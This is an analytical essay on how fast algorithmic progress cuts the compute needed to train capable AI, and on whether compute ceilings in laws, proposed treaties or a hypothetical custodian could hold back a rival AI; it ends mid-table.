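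If the fitted lines were extended to smaller amounts of compute, they would cross at about 5 × 10¹² FLOP, where the transformer has no advantage. Suppose that each future breakthrough steepens the line by the same proportion as the transformer did, and that all the lines cross at that point. Each breakthrough would then divide the distance on the logarithmic scale between the crossing and the compute needed for a given performance by 1.39.

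| Breakthroughs so far | Compute needed for the rival (FLOP) | Saving from the latest breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | |
| 1 | 10²³ | 10,000× |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 760× |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 120× |
| 4 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 31× |

After four breakthroughs, the home computer at a billion FLOP/s could train the rival in a little over a year. If every breakthrough had saved 10,000×, as the first did, three would have been more than enough, so in this example the shrinking gains mean people need one more breakthrough. The shrinking gains also keep the compute requirement from ever falling below the crossing point. But the laptop could do that much arithmetic in five seconds, so this floor would not protect a custodian that allowed any useful computer.

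Major breakthroughs may not follow this pattern, and their timing is even harder to predict. The eleven years in the study include only one, the transformer, and another could take a long time. Also, a low loss on text doesn't necessarily mean that a model can threaten a custodian.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest 2023 runs in the paper's calculation used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more than the largest experiment. Small errors in the slopes greatly change an extrapolation over that range. With the fitted values, the transformer's advantage grows about 87-fold across it. If the LSTM's α were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 29-fold.

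Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at 6,930× in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In the November revision they lowered the figure to 3,360×, with 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, coming from scale-dependent changes. Under different assumptions, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. They also cite an independent estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer was worth 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is lower than Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation for 2017.

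They might also have handicapped the LSTM by accident. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. When the team switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings could narrow the gap further or change the slope.

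These doubts mostly apply to the estimates for large runs. A run of 10¹⁸ FLOP is only about five times bigger than the largest experiment, so the finding that progress was modest at that scale depends little on extrapolation. A greater weakness is that the team may have left out improvements that matter at that scale.

One of those is the mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The paper counts it as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain grows with compute in both studies, but at different rates. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, estimated a gain of 3× for networks that use an eighth of their parts at a time and 6× for those that use a thirty-second. These networks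 need several times more text for each active weight, so the commenter argued that comparisons giving mixtures and ordinary networks the same text understate the gain.

If that is right, the paper underestimates the share of progress that depends on scale. A mixture of experts would also suit small computers badly because the machine has to store the idle experts as well as the active ones, and a count of FLOP doesn't include that memory.

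Some benefits of better data go mainly to small training runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful, because a large enough run did best with all the text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. In it, one carefully built collection had a claimed tenfold saving in compute, while most common collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

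The largest omission from these experiments is post-training. The rates of 16× to 60× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* include it, but they come from far larger models. One important form of post-training gives a model problems with checkable answers and reinforces whatever it did when it answered correctly. A very weak model almost never answers correctly, so it has little to learn from. Forethought thinks this technique probably works better at scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

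An analysis of 809 finished language models, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), suggests the opposite. Scale explained 80% to 90% of performance among the leading models, while better algorithms and companies' private techniques mattered considerably more among the rest. However, many of these other models probably learned from larger ones, which people under custody might not have.

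### Where the gains came from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the paper to work out what the progress consisted of. He thinks the transformer made a huge difference and that all later improvements to the core learning method, from 2018 to 2026, add up to perhaps 10×, or about 30% a year. That matches the 1.3× a year from Gundlach's experiments, but Byrnes drew on those experiments, so his estimate is hardly independent confirmation.

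He puts the rest of the progress in other categories. Some inventions let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Engineers also keep tuning software to particular chips, but the gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Another category is better data, including expert writing and the output of stronger models. Post-training gives models new abilities, and he does not think a single efficiency figure can measure them.

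Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years (quoted in Willison 2026). Byrnes suggests this could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from tuning software to the chips and 8× from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the FLOP required, and together they come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year. He offers the split as a plausibility check, and other splits would fit the total equally well.

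One commenter objected that the paper had tested only six innovations, and listed fifteen others that leading Chinese models use. One of these, a training method called Muon, cuts the compute needed by about half on its own. A co-author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that later innovations such as Muon matter too. The commenter also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thought Gopher's training text might explain this, since it included about twenty times as many books.

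Another commenter thought the experiments were too small to detect some improvements. That would be a serious flaw in a history of the largest models, but it matters less to a custodian, because improvements that don't show up in small runs don't help people who can only do small runs.

### Racing to train a small model

Since 2024, researchers and hobbyists have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to make one small training run as fast as possible. In the main event, contestants use eight H100 chips and a fixed body of text to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) until its loss reaches 3.28. Karpathy's version, the starting point, took the equivalent of 45 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes.

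METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a project using AI to improve AI had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster than the original time.

Since the chips have stayed the same, all of this gain comes from software. Contestants can reduce the arithmetic needed or keep the chips busier. Gundlach had AI models estimate the arithmetic behind each record, in FLOP, and found that almost all of the improvement came from reducing it. Everything else contributed only about 1.1×, perhaps because Karpathy's code was already well tuned.

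The 35-fold improvement in about two years looks much faster than the progress in Gundlach's experiments, but the contest began with a recipe close to that of 2019, and contestants could apply years of published ideas at once. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.61× a year. The record's history fits that view. The record fell 15-fold by January 2025 and then only about 2.3-fold in the next seventeen months, or 1.8× a year.

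Contestants still found larger gains than the experiments predicted. Their rate of 1.61× a year would have produced a gain of nearly 7× from 2019 to 2023, compared with the predicted 2.85×. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their models to this one target and that some of their tricks would fail in larger models, but he also thinks his team probably missed some real improvements. METR adds that the list of records omits failed ideas, and that training so small a model probably differs a lot from training one with 100 billion weights.

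A trick that works only on small models would still be useful to people under a compute ceiling, but companies have had little reason to look for one. Gundlach finds that the speedrun's improvements save slightly more compute in small models than in larger ones, whereas the transformer saved more in larger ones. The easy tricks may be running out, though. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 attempts at a version of the speedrun restricted mainly to changes in the training method. They cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

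The speedrun also holds the training text fixed, so it leaves out gains from changing that text, one of the larger sources of progress at this scale. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on a common-sense test with fewer than 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, about a tenth of what the original may have used. Gundlach estimates that counting such changes would raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year, though he has little information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. He attributes much of the difference to using text better, for example by not repeating the same pages many times, and only 2× to 4× to the quality of the text.

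If the compute a rival needs falls by a factor of 2.2 each year, a limit set at a millionth of the current requirement would last about 17 years, compared with 29 years if it falls by a factor of 1.61. People under custody could keep the gains from better training text if they kept the text itself, and 10 billion tokens, about 50 gigabytes, fit on a memory stick.

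## Would a ceiling also slow the search for better algorithms?

AI companies use some of their chips to train finished models and many others to run experiments that lead to better methods. A compute ceiling would stop most of both kinds of work. If better methods are hard to find without a lot of compute, a custodian could leave the ceiling in place longer than past rates of progress suggest.

### How experiments use compute

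Researchers test a new method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the losses. In practice they need many more than two runs, because each version has its own best learning rate and other settings, which they find by trial and error. They also have to repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the advantage grows. A team that tries ten settings for each of two designs, at 10¹⁸ FLOP a run, uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single idea, and many ideas fail. A laptop at a trillion FLOP/s would need more than seven months to do those runs.

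Poor settings can also hide a good idea. When Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout in one small LSTM, it improved as much as it would have with about eight times the compute, according to the curve they fitted to LSTMs. That is roughly the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a similarly large mistake in the transformer's settings could have made the two designs look equally good.

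Forethought argues that larger runs make such mistakes less likely. If an improvement's gain grows with scale, even a clumsy version of it stands out in a large run. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026 and someone then built a bad one, it might be only 100 times more efficient than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but its inventor would almost certainly notice. In a small run, the same clumsiness could cancel the whole gain. On this view, each increase in compute makes it possible to find new improvements, and people under a ceiling could find only those that small runs can reveal.

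Researchers could have found the transformer using small computers, since it was already at least six times as efficient as the LSTM in runs that the laptop could finish in 17 minutes. They could not have found the Chinchilla correction that way, but anyone limited to runs too small to reveal it would also have gained little from it. Missing such improvements matters more if a group secretly assembles far more computing than the ceiling allows, because it would have to train its rival AI with methods it had never tested at that size.

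Such a group could easily choose the wrong methods. Epoch AI's review of software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Others work only in large models. Training GPT-2 on people's ratings of its answers, or training it to reason through problems, would probably have been a waste of time, yet both methods probably became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone with a small computer could have thought of either idea, but would have needed a larger model to show that it worked.

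### What past discoveries cost

Published papers give some idea of how much compute a discovery takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had described their methods in detail, and in three earlier models that they built on. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper and, where he could, recorded the combined speed of the chips. The total for the transformer paper is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips.

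Barnett counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under various limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table applies his estimates to a wider range of limits and shows how long the laptop would take to reach each one.

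| Limit on total FLOP | Innovations that fit, out of 36 | Time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 9 | 12 days |
| 10¹⁹ | 11 | 4 months |
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 3 years |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 32 years |
| 10²² | 24 | 320 years |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 35 | 10,000 years |

The first row makes small computers look more useful than they were. Its nine innovations took a negligible amount of arithmetic, but researchers tested seven of them on hardware equivalent to between 5 and 480 H100s. Most of the seven are ways to divide a large training run among many chips, so people with one laptop could not test or benefit from them. That leaves two, a tool for splitting text into tokens and a technique for programming graphics chips.

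A count of innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. The transformer brought most of the progress at small scale, yet it was among the innovations that needed the least compute to develop. The laptop could repeat every training run in the original paper in about fifteen months, while a home computer at a billion FLOP/s would need nearly 1,300 years. Chinchilla's experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer's.

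The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5× a year, excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. Eight of the ten innovations from before 2020 took less compute than GPT-2, but all eight from 2024 took more. Perhaps the ideas that take little compute to find are running out. Or perhaps researchers ran bigger experiments because they had bigger computers. Barnett finds that teams with faster hardware also used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation. A custodian would want to know which explanation is right, but Barnett's data can't show it.

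His totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. Including failures could raise the totals a lot. If nine ideas in ten fail and each failure uses as much compute as a success, the laptop would need more than twelve years for the transformer instead of fifteen months. The list also omits post-training and whatever companies have kept secret.

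But these researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a tight limit, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and leave slow machines running for longer. Barnett suggests that scarcity might also lead them to look for innovations that take less compute to develop and work best in small systems.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

An economist might ask how well extra researchers can replace missing computers, rather than look at individual discoveries. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* because some people expect AI to automate AI research and improve itself very quickly, even without more chips. A ceiling raises much the same question about human researchers.

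They used a standard formula called a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

- F is the effective amount of research.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is the labor of researchers.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight compute has relative to labor.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other.

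If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who applied the same formula to programmers' work, compares strong substitutes to butter and margarine, and strong complements to left and right shoes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

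For a custodian, nearly everything depends on σ. Suppose a ceiling cuts research compute to a millionth of its former level but leaves the number of researchers unchanged. With both inputs measured relative to their former levels and γ set at 0.5 for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Research that remains | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about a third | 3 times as many |
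| 1 | a thousandth | a million times as many |
| 0.5 | two millionths | no number is enough |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how strongly the companies responded to the change. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58 (top row). If that estimate is right, a ceiling would barely slow research.

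Their other version allows for the possibility that larger models require larger experiments. It replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

E = x · (research compute / training compute).

Here x accounts for researchers using smaller experiments to predict the results of larger ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. The two versions give different estimates because a single FLOP became cheaper relative to wages while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive.

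The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. They nevertheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

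Even the second version might not help a custodian much. E depends on research compute divided by training compute, and a ceiling would shrink both. If people could train nothing larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP but had 10²⁰ FLOP for research, they could run a hundred experiments at full size. By the same measure, with x at 1, OpenAI could run only a third of a full-size experiment. A shortage of large experiments would hold back work on a rival bigger than anything people could test, but it might hardly affect the search for better small models. All of these estimates come from companies whose compute was growing, and nobody has observed a research field after a millionfold cut in compute.

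### Losing the AI systems that do research

If the custodian destroyed the weights of capable models, people would also lose a new source of help with AI research. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own estimate in September 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this figure and also proposes tracking how compute is divided among uses.

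METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

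If METR is right, AI now drives much of the progress at one leading company. But most estimates of software progress rely on models released before this speed-up. Losing AI's help would return researchers to roughly the conditions under which analysts measured progress of 3× or 10× a year. That loss alone would not push progress below those rates, but losing the chips could.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. When AI makes researchers faster, he argues, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute so that they can test more ideas, and some of the improvement comes from that compute. His calculation uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

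labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it falls between Whitfill and Wu's two results. With a millionth of the compute and the same researchers, progress would slow to about a five-hundredth of its former pace. A field that had been cutting the compute it needed to a third every year would cut it by about 0.2% a year. The formula is a rough guide to how companies work today, and it may fail completely when compute falls this far. But it shows that a ceiling could slow research enormously even if people can partly make up for missing compute.

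### Old ideas and unlimited time

People under a ceiling would still start far ahead of the researchers who invented these methods. They would already know about transformers, Adam and training models to reason, so they wouldn't need the compute that Barnett estimated for discovering such methods. They could also do a good deal of the research on paper. Thirteen of Barnett's 36 innovations are more efficient ways to compute exactly the same result, so a mathematician can check that they are correct without training anything. However, these mainly save time or memory, and would barely reduce the FLOP that a rival needs.

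Some of the most important ideas in AI were developed with very little computing power. Nearly all training today uses backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, using machines far slower than a modern phone. One of their demonstration networks learned roughly a hundred facts about two family trees. Most of the field recognized how much the method could do only after 2012, when a network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

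Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 and tested it on artificial puzzles, such as remembering a symbol across a long sequence. Nearly twenty years later, Google built its translation service on LSTMs. In both cases small computers were enough to develop the idea but not to show its value. People under custody could likewise accumulate ideas without knowing which ones mattered. That would be fairly safe for the custodian while the ceiling held, but if the ceiling failed, people could test decades of ideas at once.

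They would also have as much time as they liked, though time alone may bring less progress than historical rates suggest. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. AI companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. Under a fixed ceiling, compute would stop growing, and the number of researchers might too.

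Suppose that progress depends on the total research people have ever done, as economists usually model it. A field that doubles its effort every year does as much work in six years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63) as a field that stays at its first-year level does in 63 years. A ceiling at a millionth of a rival's compute would also last six years if software progress continued at 10× a year, or nearly thirteen at 3× a year.

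| Yearly growth in research effort before the ceiling | Years of constant effort to match 6 years of growth | Years of constant effort to match 13 years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 13 | 98 |
| 1.6× | 26 | 749 |
| 2× | 63 | 8,191 |

Some evidence supports the middle row. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula increases research effort by about 1.6× a year, or more if companies are also adding researchers.

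A real ceiling would cut research effort as well as stop its growth, which would make these periods longer. Adding researchers would shorten them, and many could be added because AI companies employ only a tiny fraction of the people who could do this work. In this model progress keeps slowing but never stops, so a custodian that kept the same ceiling forever would still eventually face a rival. The model also assumes smooth progress, but most of the progress at small scale came from the transformer alone. Someone could find another idea that good in the first decade under the ceiling or in the fiftieth, and the laptop might be enough to test it.

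## What do compute thresholds in laws and proposed treaties show?

Lawmakers have already had to choose compute thresholds that separate ordinary AI models from worrying ones. Their task is easier than a custodian's because they can correct a mistake in a later law, and most of them want to monitor AI developers rather than stop them. But their thresholds also become less reliable as better methods reduce the compute needed to build a worrying model.

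A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute that a developer may exceed only by accepting legal duties, such as testing a model or reporting accidents. A *compute ceiling* is a limit that nobody may exceed. The laws now in force contain thresholds, while ceilings appear only in proposals, mostly by people who fear superintelligence.

### Laws that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can add models below it.

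In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had only to report on their training plans, security and safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American bills often use a high compute threshold inspired by it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10²⁶. New York has amended its act to resemble California's law.

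| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures, incident reports | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ | Independent evaluation, reports | Proposed |

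These laws also have to define which operations count, or a developer could split training into several stages and keep each one below the threshold. California's definition, as published by Counsel Stack, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Distillation is harder to cover, because a small model can gain abilities from a model that took far more compute to train. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by including models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

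Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Its higher tiers depend on how much a developer has spent on AI over the previous three years.

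The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a ceiling on compute. It would let a federal agency hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to their models, and compute is one of those inputs. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold if it fell 3× a year, or about thirtyfold if it fell 10× a year.

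### Why a fixed line drifts

As companies use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models. In October 2023, no known model had used 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about ten times that much. In 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

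Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build models with dangerous abilities using less compute than the threshold. GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was one of the few models above the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. A year later, DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests after using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a seventh of the compute, which is a reduction of about 3× a year.

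A regulator who wants to watch the leading companies therefore has a reason to keep raising the threshold, while one who worries about a particular ability has a reason to keep lowering it. The AI Act allows for both by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, so that it keeps up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware and still reflects the state of the art.

A custodian would mostly face pressure to lower its compute limit, because it is concerned with a fixed level of ability. It would also have no reason to exempt developers based on money. A federal draft from June 2026, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, covers only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. This spares start-ups from paperwork, but a custodian would worry about a group with little money and an unusually good algorithm.

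### A poor measure of risk, or a good first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made one of the best-known cases against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, surpassed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

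The two models differ less in training compute than in size, because Meta used over four times as much text. By the 6 × N × D rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Llama model, released seven months later, took about 7 × 10²³, or about a fifth as much.

Hooker also objects that training compute doesn't account for improvements made after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step. Most gave the same improvement as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some the same as a twentyfold increase. Those that needed extra training typically added less than 1% to the original training cost. A model well under a threshold could therefore perform like one well above it.

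She recommends thresholds that move automatically, for instance by covering a set percentage of each year's models. She also recommends an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A percentage threshold would not help a custodian, since some models would always fall below it, however capable they all became.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers in AI governance, defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not alone determine what developers must do. But they consider it the best available first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can verify it, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and use the results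 to decide what to require of their developers.

Hooker and her opponents both want regulators to revise the compute threshold and use other measures alongside it. They disagree mainly about how many dangerous models a threshold would miss, and whether one that misses that many is still worth having.

Many mistakes are tolerable under a law of this kind. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests. If it misses a dangerous one, the authorities may notice later and step in. The case for using compute as a first filter depends on these later checks, which a simple ceiling lacks. A custodian that permitted everything below 10²⁴ FLOP without examining it would be relying on compute alone, which Heim and Koessler advise against even for ordinary regulation.

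### Proposals to forbid large training runs

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *TIME* that a pause was not enough. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and set a worldwide ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

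Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into a short draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Its main provision would ban AI systems that exceed an agreed amount of compute. Countries would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate to create an agency to enforce the ban.

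MIRI has since produced a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, who helped draft it, also wrote the study of catch-up progress and the survey of how much compute past innovations took. The draft would set a ceiling, the "Strict Threshold", that nobody could cross without a special exemption.

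| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, approved techniques only, monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |
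| Research that would help people build superintelligence | Restricted |

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Many have public weights, and the drafters accept that nobody could stop people from running them. They think existing models are not dangerous enough for this to matter. If the drafters were wrong, the treaty would have to control running models as well as training them, which would take much more intrusive monitoring.

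The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit. The number is partly a compromise with what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to detect and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits. According to a note in the draft, 16 chips is twice the number that the book describes as clearly safe.

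### A number nobody knows

In *TIME*, Yudkowsky did not say how low the ceiling should start. MIRI's team had to choose a level, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says "nobody knows" how high would be too high.

Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, do not help much. They can predict a model's loss from the amount of compute used, but the loss does not show whether the model could carry out AI research or plan an attack. Someone would have to connect the loss to real-world abilities, and tests of those abilities are unreliable. The prediction also holds only if methods and data stay the same. Both are improving quickly, so a prediction for 10²⁴ FLOP soon goes out of date.

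So the team used existing models to choose a ceiling. Models trained with 10²² FLOP had seemed harmless. DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and the team did not believe that even the best models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would limit new models to somewhat less compute than these two used, and far less than the leading models used. It would still let anyone with permission and about a million dollars train a fairly capable model.

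The post calls the choice a gamble and describes two bets. The first is that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. The second is that nobody could do it with 10²² FLOP using methods discovered illegally afterwards. Monitored projects may use only techniques on an approved list, so a secret invention would be most useful in runs too small for anyone to inspect.

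MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. A custodian would have the same reason to set a low limit, because even if it knew far more about AI than the drafters did, it would still have to guess what people could discover.

The margin may also be smaller than it looks, because the team imagined the treaty starting one or two years after they wrote. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a 2025 run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it falls 10× a year, the permitted run would match a 2025 run of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. That is about the scale of GPT-4.5, which was one of the largest models in the world in 2025.

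### Why a cap alone would fail

Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that the treaty bans training above 10²⁴. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold before the ability fits under the ceiling. At 3× a year that takes

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

and at 10× a year it takes two. At Scher's own later estimate of 20×, it takes about eighteen months.

Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the ceiling. For a treaty to give the same protection each year, its ceiling would have to fall by the same factor as the amount of compute AI needs. Scher and colleagues point out that the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast. The table starts from their limits and shows how both would fall.

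| Years after the treaty starts | Training ceiling at 3× a year (FLOP) | Unmonitored speed at 3× (FLOP/s) | Training ceiling at 10× a year (FLOP) | Unmonitored speed at 10× (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
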